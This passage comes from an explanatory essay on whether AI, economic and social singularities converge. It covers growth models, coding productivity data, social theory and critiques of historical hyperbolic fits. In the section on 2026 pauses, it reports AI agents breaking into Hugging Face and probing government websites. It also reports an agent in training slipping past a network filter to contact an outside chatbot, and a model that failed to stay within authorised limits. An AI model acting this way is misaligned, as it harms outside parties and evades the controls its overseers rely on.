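| Tasks that machines can eventually do | Capital's share of income | Long-run growth |
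|---|---|---|
| 97% | Falls to zero | About 0.5% a year |
| All but a share that shrinks towards zero | Stays near 36% | About 19% a year |
| All | Rises to 100% | Explodes |

The first row is a pure case of Baumol's cost disease. Machines do nearly everything, but their output is so cheap that almost all income goes to the people doing the remaining 3%. The three futures look the same for the next 75 years, so no one living through them could tell from growth figures whether an explosion was coming.

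In the faster simulation, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Income can become infinite even though the elasticity is still 0.3, because once machines do every task, no human weak link is left and the machines keep improving. The short proof leaves out this case.

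The paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers have already changed. In slides for a talk in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) put 2040 growth in the faster simulation at 13%, up from just under 10% in March. That simulation also starts at more than twice the actual growth rate, so it is better read as an extreme case than as a forecast.

The model's threshold for an explosion is uncomfortably close to the historical record. If ℓ is how fast workers improve, x the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g the initial growth of total output, an explosion is possible when

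(ℓ + x/(1 − σ))/g > 1

If workers improve by 0.5% a year and output grows by 3%, x has to exceed a threshold of about 1.75%. The estimate for American business since 1950 is 1.7%, and the figure for computers is about 4%. These measurements are too rough to show which side of the threshold the economy is on, but past automation does suggest that an economy close to it would take many decades to look unusual.

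### Whether AI would automate the weak links

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts most of this theory but rejects its dates. The blogger argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030. On that assumption, growth would reach at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti expect some work to stay hard to automate for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. The blogger thinks that by about 2030 AI will be better than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires.

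The two sides therefore disagree mainly about robots. The blog post cites AI's rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks and claims that the pattern extends to physical tasks. That claim most needs evidence, because safely lifting a frightened patient is much harder for a robot than folding a shirt in a laboratory. But the blogger is right that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, could hardly reflect the effects of recent AI.

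Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in the model one general stock of ideas improves every task, whereas in practice companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no separate category for ideas about AI, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose number would grow with investment, to relieve the shortage of human labour.

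The point about research is the strongest of these, and it follows from Baumol's logic. As a slow task takes up more of total spending, the reward for automating it grows. In Jones and Tonetti's model, rising wages push firms to adopt machines but don't redirect research. However, high cost hasn't been enough so far to get nursing and teaching automated, though both have been expensive for a long time and whoever automated them would have become very rich. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them.

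Some weak links would remain even if robots did all human work. The blogger expects these to be physical limits such as energy.

### Where the gains from AI coding went

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, directly measures a bottleneck in the gap between coding activity and software releases. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

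| Stage of software production | Output after adopting AI tools, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each step towards a finished product, and people still have to review changes and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. In the two-input formula above, that elasticity would cap the total at 1.26, no matter how much code AI wrote.

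The effect is even weaker outside the developers' own work. After mid-2025, more new apps appeared in three of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

This is good evidence against judging AI's effect by the amount of code. The eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic, for example, comes from an early stage of the chain. But the study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, such as the code for AI experiments, which an AI laboratory can use without releasing. The bottleneck can also change, since autocomplete raised releases by 10% and agents working alongside developers raised them by 20%. If later models write code that needs less review, more of the gain should reach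 the end of the chain.

### Breakdowns spread more easily than growth

Weak links slow the benefits of AI but don't protect against its harms. In the working paper with the same title as his talk, Jones notes that they may even make the risks arrive sooner, because breaking one link can disable the whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would add little to total output, but someone could use it to attack the financial system.

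A model of industries that buy from one another has the same asymmetry. *The role of substitution elasticity in Domar aggregation* (Nakano and Nishimura, 2025) examines how prices respond to productivity changes. In one example, two industries depend heavily on each other's products and the elasticity of substitution is 1.5. If both become 67% more productive, prices fall to zero, so a finite improvement produces a singularity. In another example, the elasticity is 0.9 and no improvement can reduce prices to zero, but prices become infinite if productivity in both industries falls to about a third of its normal level.

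Nakano and Nishimura caution that these singularities come from the formula, which allows substitution without limit. Real industries would shut down or change their methods long before prices became infinite. Still, if the elasticity between domains is low, as the evidence from software and computing suggests, a shared collapse is easier to produce than a shared explosion of growth. That result also fits the tipping cascades in the previous section, which require no growth.

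### Rosa on acceleration and falling out of step

The hashtag figures seemed to fit Hartmut Rosa's theory of acceleration, but Rosa doesn't expect the parts of society to stay synchronized as they speed up. In *Social Acceleration*, first published in German in 2005, he distinguishes faster technology, faster social change and a faster pace of life, and argues that they drive one another in a circle. New technology changes how people work and live. Skills and habits then go out of date sooner, so people hurry to keep up. Because they are short of time, they want technology that saves it.

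Technology often fails to save time because people do more with it. An email might take half as long as a letter, but someone who sends three times as many emails as they once sent letters spends 50% more time on correspondence. Rosa adds three outside forces that sustain the cycle of acceleration: economic competition, the hope of fitting more experience into one life, and the division of society into specialised areas that each generate more to do.

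The circle is a joint process in the sense of the first section, but Rosa doesn't measure whether each turn is stronger than the last. One of its links is also limited, since the pace of life can't rise indefinitely when people have only 24 hours in a day and sleep for some of them. AI agents that shop, write and negotiate for people might loosen this limit, because one person could have many agents working at once. The circle would then speed up partly because agents were doing what people used to do themselves.

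Rosa's other main argument is that areas of society differ in how far they can speed up, and so fall out of step. He calls this desynchronisation, and democratic politics is his central example. A market can react in a fraction of a second, but a parliament has to hear objections and assemble a majority, which takes longer as a society becomes more diverse. He expects decisions to move to faster institutions such as governments' executive branches, courts and markets, while parliaments mostly react to events.

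The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force more than three years later, in August 2024. ChatGPT was released in the meantime, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models that the original proposal lacked.

But a slow institution can sometimes control a fast process by setting automatic limits beforehand. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, too quickly for officials to respond. Regulators approved automatic trading halts for individual shares about five weeks later, and took nearly five months to publish an explanation of the crash. The halts can keep up with the market because nobody has to debate each one. They work because regulators could specify in advance what counts as a dangerous price movement. Specifying a dangerous step in AI research would be much harder.

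### Luhmann on a society without a centre

For Luhmann, the parts of modern society differ in speed and also in the kind of distinction each one makes. Science sorts claims into true and false, law sorts actions into legal and illegal, and the economy depends on whether somebody pays. Neither these systems nor politics can make another's distinction, so a company can pay for a study but can't make the result true by paying.

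The systems still affect one another through fixed points of contact. For example, taxes connect politics to the economy, and a constitution connects politics to law. Each system responds in its own terms, so a scientific warning may move share prices, prompt a lawsuit or become an election issue. Luhmann concluded that modern society has no top or centre from which anyone could direct the whole. On his account, politics is only one system among others, although governments claim to direct society.

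If Luhmann is right, the domains could not form one order with a single centre of decision, the fourth meaning of "converge" in the first section. They could still break at the same time. In *Ecological Communication* (1986), he warned that modern society might respond too little to its natural environment while a disturbance in one of its systems set off excessive reactions in others.

Soviet history is some evidence for his view. Soviet leaders had power over courts, factories and laboratories, and from the 1930s they backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics. Dismissing and imprisoning his opponents did not make his theories correct, and Soviet biology fell behind for decades.

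Advanced AI might weaken Luhmann's argument that society has no centre. One company's models could review scientific papers, trade shares and draft laws, giving the company influence over science, the economy and politics at once. Luhmann's followers could reply that a model would still have to assess papers by their truth and trades by their profit. The systems would then remain distinct, but whoever controlled the models could favour one outcome in all of them and so act as a centre. Luhmann's theory is also hard to test, because its defenders can redescribe almost any apparent centre as just another system.

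### The pauses of 2026

People can also slow a domain on purpose. Jedlička's social singularity would be a brake of this kind. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. They can choose whether to invent something and whether to adopt it, and AI companies used both choices in 2026.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

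OpenAI paused work again in September. Press Trust of India reported that the company paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run slipped past a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents probing US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

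These steps have had no measurable effect on the pace of AI so far, though the available measures could hardly have detected one. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the 14 that Epoch AI gives as the trend since September 2024. Astra came out on 3 September, so the August pause is the only one of these steps that could have affected its score. At 16 points a year, two weeks of progress is about 0.6 points, which is hard to detect when two editions of Epoch's tables differ by 0.4 points on a single older model. A six-month pause by every leading company would leave the best score about 8 points lower than it would otherwise have been, which should be detectable.

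Rivals also kept going, with Anthropic launching Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announcing Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. A pause at one company can delay its products without delaying the best model available. Shelving a release slows adoption, but the company can still use the model internally, so it slows the economy more than the feedback loop in AI research.

### Proposals to set a common pace

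In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps to address the problem of rivals: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators could find that a company was moving too fast, but only the other two steps would slow anyone down. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed.

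Companies have a clear reason to wait for one another to pause first. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over a competitor. If every company adopted that rule, at most one would ever have to pause, and none would if the race was close.

Governments haven't filled the gap. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it includes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These commitments are voluntary and don't limit how much computing power a company uses or how quickly it trains new models. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

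Slowing every leading AI company would require an authority that could inspect data centres in rival countries and punish evasion. Such an authority would have some of the powers of Bostrom's singleton, at least over AI. Preventing runaway technological progress could therefore bring politics closer to a single centre, though none of the voluntary measures of 2026 would do so.

### Electricity

Power supply limits AI whether or not companies agree to slow down. Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the largest site doubled its power every year, it would need nearly 1,000 gigawatts after ten years, more than a quarter of the world's current average electricity output. More efficient chips can delay this limit, but grid connections and power stations often take years to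 build.

Electricity already affects some companies' plans. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his problem had shifted from a shortage of chips to a shortage of powered sites to plug them into. The shortage hasn't stopped the spending boom, although chips add no computing power until they are running.

A shortage of electricity would hold back an industrial explosion more than a software explosion, which could run for a time on chips that companies have already installed. A company that couldn't get more electricity would also have a stronger reason to make its software more efficient. Electricity limits might therefore speed up the feedback loop within AI research while slowing the wider loop through industry, leaving a longer gap between a break in technology and a break in the economy.

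## Whether the historical curves point to one date

Several researchers have fitted hyperbolic curves to historical figures for population, output and share prices, and to lists of great events, and found that the curves become infinite at roughly the same date. If they are right, the domains could be heading for one event, even though nobody has identified the mechanism. Bottlenecks such as electricity suggest instead that technology and the economy would reach their singularities years apart.

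### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday* (1960). According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), they used 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. They argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster instead of running into its limits sooner. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives their growth equation:

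dN/dt = aN^(1+k)

The best fit had k close to 1, which makes this the hyperbolic equation from the first section. With N as the population and t as the year, the fitted curve was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula becomes infinite at 2026.87, in mid-November 2026. Von Foerster chose the 13th because it was his birthday and fell on a Friday. The fit's margin of error was 5.5 years either way, according to HeadTopics' *Weltuntergang 2026*.

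The date has now passed. HeadTopics reports that about 8.3 billion people were alive that day, whereas the formula gives 179 billion for a year earlier. But the formula had worked well for several decades.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

Umpleby titled a 1987 paper *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and population fell behind the formula only around 1993, according to IBTimes UK. Growth had begun to slow much earlier. bzh.life's *«Кінець світу» 13 листопада 2026 року не настав* (2026) puts the peak growth rate in 1963, while Johansen and Sornette put it in 1970, at 2.1% a year. The formula required only 1.7% in 1970, so population was pulling ahead of it. By 1980 the formula required 2.1%, but actual growth was down to 1.8%. Comparing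 totals instead of growth rates would not have shown the change for more than a decade.

Demographers correctly objected at the time that a population can't double in less than nine months, but this limit would have made little difference. In the formula, each doubling takes about half the time left before the predicted date, so doublings become shorter than nine months only in the last year and a half. By then there would already have been about 120 billion people. Falling birth rates stopped the runaway growth some 60 years before that point.

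The subtitle of the 1960 paper made the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia. It didn't, and the United Nations now expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Vesti.bg's *Проучване от 1960 г* (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that von Foerster was right about the past and wrong about the future. Even the historical data don't determine the date very precisely. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a singularity around 2100 also fits them reasonably well if k is 1.17.

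### Population and share prices around 2052

Forty years later, Johansen and Sornette added world output and stock market indices to the population data and concluded that all of them pointed to a critical time of 2052, give or take ten years. This is the main evidence that different domains share a date, but it is less direct than it sounds.

The first fits used a simple curve in which the time left before the critical date, t_c − t, is raised to some power. Estimating t_c from the data gave 2078 for population, 2067 for the S&P index of American shares and 2068 for the Dow Jones. The dates for population and the Dow moved to the 2050s only when the curve included oscillations whose peaks come closer together as the critical date approaches. If one peak comes 270 years before that date, the next three come about 100, 37 and 14 years before it.

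Johansen and Sornette tried such oscillations because they occur in some physical systems that approach a breaking point, such as materials under stress. Adding them also reduced the typical error of the population fit to about a quarter of its previous size. But the curve with oscillations has seven adjustable numbers, and the population series had at most 19 points. Johansen and Sornette acknowledge that many of those points are themselves estimates from statistical models.

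They fitted the Dow with a still more flexible curve, which had nine adjustable parameters. They discarded most of the solutions because some parameters had implausible values. Five remained, with critical times of 2053, 2046, 2067, 2009 and 2007. The first two had errors of 0.23582 and 0.23584, so the 2053 solution fit the data barely better than the 2046 one.

Johansen and Sornette fitted the world output curve using three singularity dates chosen in advance, 2040, 2050 and 2060, rather than estimating a separate date for output. The curve fitted satisfactorily, so the claim that output becomes singular in 2052 means little more than that a date around then is acceptable.

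They also fitted a power law to the logarithm of output, though the coupled growth model they offer as an explanation predicts a power law for output itself. Output grows faster near the singularity if its logarithm follows the power law. For example, say output is 100 when 40 years remain and 10,000 when 20 remain. If output follows a power law, it reaches 1 million when 10 years remain, because each halving of the time left multiplies it by the same factor. If its logarithm does, as in their fits, output reaches 100 million. Fitting the logarithm also makes the result depend on the currency unit. Measuring output in cents instead of dollars adds a constant to its logarithm, so a series that fits a pure power law in one unit won't fit it in another.

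Johansen and Sornette took logarithms partly to reduce the effect of inflation on share prices. A logarithm turns steady inflation into a straight line, but American inflation was not steady. Consumer prices were about the same in 1913 as in the 1790s, then rose roughly 17-fold by 2000. Share prices in dollars would therefore curve upwards on a logarithmic scale even if real growth had been constant. They report that removing an average inflation rate of 4% leaves the results qualitatively the same. But subtracting an average lowers the slope by the same amount in every year, so the curve caused by the change in inflation remains.

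### The Dow at 100,000

The Dow fit also predicted that the index would rise from around 11,000 in early 2000 to 36,000–40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026.

The first part of the prediction was only a few years early, since the Dow passed 36,000 in November 2021 and 40,000 in May 2024. The second part, 100,000 in 2026, was far too high. The Dow ended 2025 at about 48,000. The predicted rise from about 38,000 in 2019 required growth of nearly 15% a year. From the end of 1999 to the end of 2025, the Dow grew by an average of a little under 6% a year, which shows no sign of acceleration.

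Johansen and Sornette warned readers not to trust the extrapolation close to the singularity. But 2026 was 27 years before their critical time, so the curve failed in a period for which they had considered it informative. They had also cited, as agreeing with their forecast, three popular books that predicted a Dow of 36,000, 40,000 and 100,000. All three books came out in 1999, near the top of a stock market bubble, and the data for the fit ended that same year.

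### The defence that singularities are rounded off

Population growth had already been slowing for 30 years when Johansen and Sornette published. They attributed the slowdown to friction and finite size, which they said round off the singularity in any real system. Their example is a coin spinning on a table, which rattles faster as it approaches a singularity in the equations, until air resistance and contact with the table stop it. They point out that population growth peaked about 80 years before the critical time, a gap of only 4% of the 2,000 years they studied.

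This is a reasonable defence of singularities as signs of a regime change, but a poor defence of the date. The 4% looks small only because the series starts in the year 0. If the series started in 1800, the figure would be about a third. If a slowdown 80 years early counts as rounding, it is hard to say what would count as a failed prediction. Physicists can measure a coin's friction and calculate when the rounding should begin, but nobody did the equivalent for population before the slowdown.

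### Lists of evolutionary milestones

The historian Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found even closer agreement in two lists of great events. Theodore Modis compiled one of them, with 27 entries from the first stars to the internet, and Kurzweil used it in his 2005 book. The physicist Alexander Panov compiled the other, with 20 entries from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. For each event, Korotayev divided 1 by the number of years until the next event, which gives a rate of events per year. The best-fitting curves were

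Modis's list: rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Panov's list: rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)

Each curve accounts for about 99.9% of the variation. The two authors had no sources in common, and their lists share only one event with about the same name and date. Panov's date also matches von Foerster's. Korotayev had serious doubts about how both men selected and dated their events, but the agreement persuaded him that the pattern was real.

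Listing fewer events the further back one looks would produce the same agreement. Suppose someone in the year 2000 lists events that happened 1,024, 512, 256 and 128 years ago, and so on. The gap after each event is half its distance from the present, so the rate in year t is exactly 2/(2000 − t) events per year. That is almost the same as both of Korotayev's equations, and it would hold whatever the events were. A scholar who did this in the year 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500. People know recent history in more detail, so two scholars could easily select events this way independently.

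The near-perfect fit is also weak evidence for any particular date. Moving the singularity from 2029 to 2059 changes the time between it and an event two million years ago by less than 0.002%. The date therefore depends on the last few entries, whose importance is hardest to judge.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, refitted both lists and dated the singularity to 2058 using Modis's and 2016 using Panov's. Twenty years of that difference come from an error. Modis counted his ages back from 2000, but Bellina and colleagues counted them back from 2020, which puts the discovery of DNA's structure around 1970 instead of 1950. Panov himself had put the singularity in 2004, and another Russian researcher, Sergey Grinchenko, used a similar series to put it in 1981.

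Measuring the same quantity throughout is one way to avoid the selection problem. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, Chaisson (2012) uses the energy that flows through each gram of a system per second. This is higher in plants and animals than in stars, and higher still in modern societies and their machines. He calls any major milestone a "singularity" and doesn't rank the next one above earlier ones, so the curves have no special event to converge on.

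Korotayev reads the date, around 2029, as an inflection point after which evolution on Earth slows down, as population growth did, so he doesn't expect technology to take off then either. Later data support this reading for population, but the milestone lists can't support it because they stop around 2000.

### Steps in place of a hyperbola

World output can also fit a curve with no singularity. In a 2000 working paper, the economist Robin Hanson analysed estimates of output since prehistoric times. Johansen and Sornette report that he described the record as the sum of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, each growing over a hundred times faster than the one before. The growth rate is steady within each period and jumps when a faster exponential takes over.

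Hanson also plotted the same data against the time left until 2050 and found a reasonably straight line, as a hyperbola would give, with wiggles at the transitions. The data therefore fit both a hyperbola, in which growth becomes infinite at a particular date, and a series of steps, which implies no such date. If growth comes in steps, it will stay roughly as it is unless there is another one. A new step of the same size as before would shorten the economy's doubling time from 23 years to about 12 weeks. Two past transitions are too few to show whether a third will come, or when.

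David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2020, builds random shocks into a model of world output, so it gives a range of possible dates instead of one. The median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman did not expect infinite output and took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable over the long run than steady recent growth suggests. Growth in recent decades was also slower than his model predicted, much as population growth fell short of von Foerster's formula.

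A model with shocks is an improvement because a war or a plague affects output for many years, and an ordinary fit treats each bad year as an independent error. But Roodman relied on the same kind of rough estimates for early history as everyone else, so his date doesn't independently confirm theirs.

### Five measures of AI

AI progress offers fresh data, which should make a shared date easier to detect. Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post from February, came close to a direct test. It took five series:

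- scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge for language models
- the amount of text a dollar buys from a model
- the time between major model releases
- the number of papers on "emergent" behaviour over the past year
- the share of code that GitHub's Copilot writes

Each of the five series was fitted with its own hyperbola, but all five had to become infinite on the same date. The best shared date was infinitely far away, because straight lines fitted most of the data best and a hyperbola with a distant singularity is almost straight over a few years. Any finite date the method gave would have been the end of the range it searched.

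When Pedersen fitted the series separately, only the number of papers on emergence curved towards a finite date, in 2034. Without that series, there was no finite date. Pedersen later corrected three wrong MMLU scores, and the date stayed the same to the millisecond because MMLU had no influence on it. The Copilot series had only two points, so for any date, some hyperbola fits them perfectly.

Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them accelerates. The claim about excitement resembles Jedlička's idea that society could break in anticipation of the technology. But the constant rate of improvement doesn't follow from the data. The prices were on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means exponential growth, and MMLU scores can't go above 100%, so they couldn't have followed a hyperbola for long. The number of papers on a fashionable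 topic is also a doubtful sign of a singularity, since fashions usually level off. Still, this is the only one of these studies that fitted several series to a shared date and tested whether the data supported it, and it found that they didn't.

### The hyperbola in METR's data

A 2025 blog post, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, applied a hyperbola to METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI models can complete. It used the curve

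H = A/(t_c − t)^q

and found that it fitted better than an exponential. The critical time depended on q. It was 6 November 2025 for q = 1, 6 May 2026 for q = 2 and 15 November 2026 for q = 3, two days after von Foerster's doomsday. Higher values of q fitted even better, but the author set them aside because they left too long between month-long tasks and infinite ones.

A reader soon found a mistake in the comparison. The author had fitted the hyperbola to the time horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, and judged both by their errors in the original units. Fitting logarithms keeps percentage errors small, whereas errors in the original units depend almost entirely on the largest values. If a curve is 10% off for horizons of 1, 10 and 100 minutes, the error at 100 minutes accounts for 99% of the total squared error.

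When the reader fitted both curves the same way, the exponential fit better, with an error of 0.107 compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. It also fit better when both were fitted to logarithms. The author checked, agreed and added a note to the post. The first two dates then passed without AI becoming able to do tasks of any length. But METR's data don't rule out faster-than-exponential growth. Some curves that speed up without becoming infinite fit about as well as the exponential, and so do S-curves that level off.

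### Dates that recede

If a critical time is real, estimates of it should stay about the same as new data arrive. Johansen and Sornette repeated their population fit without the latest points to show that it was robust, but the estimated date seems to move later as more recent data are included.

| Last population figure used | Critical time | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
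| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| October 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

Over about 30 years of data, the critical time moved back by 28 years. The last row adds only one data point to the row above it, and that point moved the date by six years. The published range of 2052 ± 10 years covers most of these results but not the first row, which the paper treats as an outlier. The range measures the spread among estimates from the population series alone, so it can't show how well the population date agrees with dates from other series.

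Bellina and colleagues illustrate the same problem by saying that Charlemagne, using data up to 800, would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon one only 30 years ahead. These numbers can't be right as stated. On a simple hyperbola, the time left is 1 divided by the growth rate, so 30 years would require growth of 3.3% a year, but Kremer's figure for 1800 is 0.6%. The 300 and 30 years were probably meant as margins of error around von Foerster's date.

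The singularity date implied by Kremer's population growth rates depends on which year's rate is used. The 0.06% rate in AD 1 implies a singularity in about 1668, the rate in 1800 implies 1967, and the 2% rate in 1960 implies 2010. Growth then slowed, and the projected date got further away as time passed. The 1.8% rate in 1980 implies about 2036, and the rate of just under 1% in 2020 implies a date after 2120.

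A fit can hide this if it gives early centuries a lot of weight. Bellina and colleagues fitted population from 1000 to 2020 and got a singularity in 2084, with a margin of error of only 0.6 years. Their formula implies that population should have grown by about 120 million in the year after 2020, but the actual increase averaged 75 million. They describe this as agreement, but a formula that overestimates growth by 60% in the first year is a poor basis for predicting a date 64 years away.

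Bellina and colleagues also question whether the date means anything in principle. People are born and events happen one at a time, and a model that moves forward in steps never becomes infinite. For example, if x starts at 1 and follows dx/dt = x², it becomes infinite at t = 1. If x is updated only every 0.25 units of time, it is 3.7 at t = 1 and passes 3,000 by t = 2. Growth is still explosive, so the step model gives no reason to expect a slowdown, but the exact date depends on treating growth as continuous, which is a mathematical convenience.

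### Shared data and shared causes

The published dates don't agree as well as any one paper suggests.

| Series | Critical time |
|---|---|
| World population | 2027 (von Foerster and colleagues); 2056 with oscillations, 2078 without (Johansen and Sornette); 2084 (Bellina and colleagues) |
| World output | 2047 (Roodman); 2048 (Bellina and colleagues) |
| Dow Jones | 2053 with oscillations, 2068 without (Johansen and Sornette) |
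| Modis's milestones | 2029 (Korotayev); 2058 (Bellina and colleagues) |
| Panov's milestones | 2004 (Panov); 2016 (Bellina and colleagues); 2027 (Korotayev) |
| Papers on emergence | 2034 (Pedersen) |

The dates for population alone span 57 years, so some pair of dates from different series will almost always match. Wide margins also make agreement easy. A separate analysis of economic crises gave 2080, with a margin of 30 years, and Johansen and Sornette cite it as compatible with their 2052. If critical times were scattered at random over this century, one in five would fall within ten years of 2052.

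Some of the agreement between the curves comes from how the data were put together. Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so historians estimate it largely by multiplying population by a guess at income per person. The early part of the output curve therefore has much the same shape as the population curve. The six stock indices also overlap, so they don't amount to six independent tests. The S&P and the Dow cover many of the same American companies, and the world index in the study includes the European one.

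Even accurate and separately measured series could give similar dates without sharing a singularity. Industrialisation raised population, output and share prices together, so their curves all bend upwards in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. A hyperbola fitted to any series that bends this way will become infinite some decades after the data end. Industrialisation is a common stress of the kind Lawrence and colleagues describe, and it would produce similar dates even if the series had no effect on one another afterwards.

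Researchers also tend to choose series that accelerate. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of American patents has grown only exponentially since the later nineteenth century, with no critical time. Bornmann and colleagues found no singularity in the growth of scientific papers either. These two series are closer to technological progress than population or share prices are, so their absence from most lists of converging curves is a serious omission.

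### What a sound test would need

Researchers would have to choose the series, the units, the starting year and the formula before looking at the results. They would then fit each series with a hyperbola and its rivals, including an exponential, a sequence of steps and an S-curve, and measure the errors the same way for every curve. They should also penalize a curve for extra adjustable numbers, because otherwise adding oscillations will nearly always seem to improve the fit.

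The next test would be to fit the curves without the recent data. A curve fitted to data up to 1950 should predict the following decades better than other curves do, and its critical time should stay at the same date as later data are added. The population fits and the Dow forecast both fail this test.

The claim that the curves share a date also needs its own test. Researchers could fit the series twice, first with a separate date for each and then with one date for all, and measure how much worse the second fit is. Pedersen did part of this for AI. Researchers could also check the method by running it on simulated series that grow exponentially with random shocks and have no singularity. If it often finds a shared date in those, finding one in the historical data is only weak evidence that the date is real.

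The hardest part of testing whether the curves point to one date would be finding independent series. Kremer's comparison of societies that had no contact with one another is a good model, but global trade and communication have left almost no such societies. Better evidence would now come from events that directly affect only one domain, such as a sudden shortage of chips. Researchers could then see whether growth in the other domains changed as well, which they can't learn from the date on a fitted curve.
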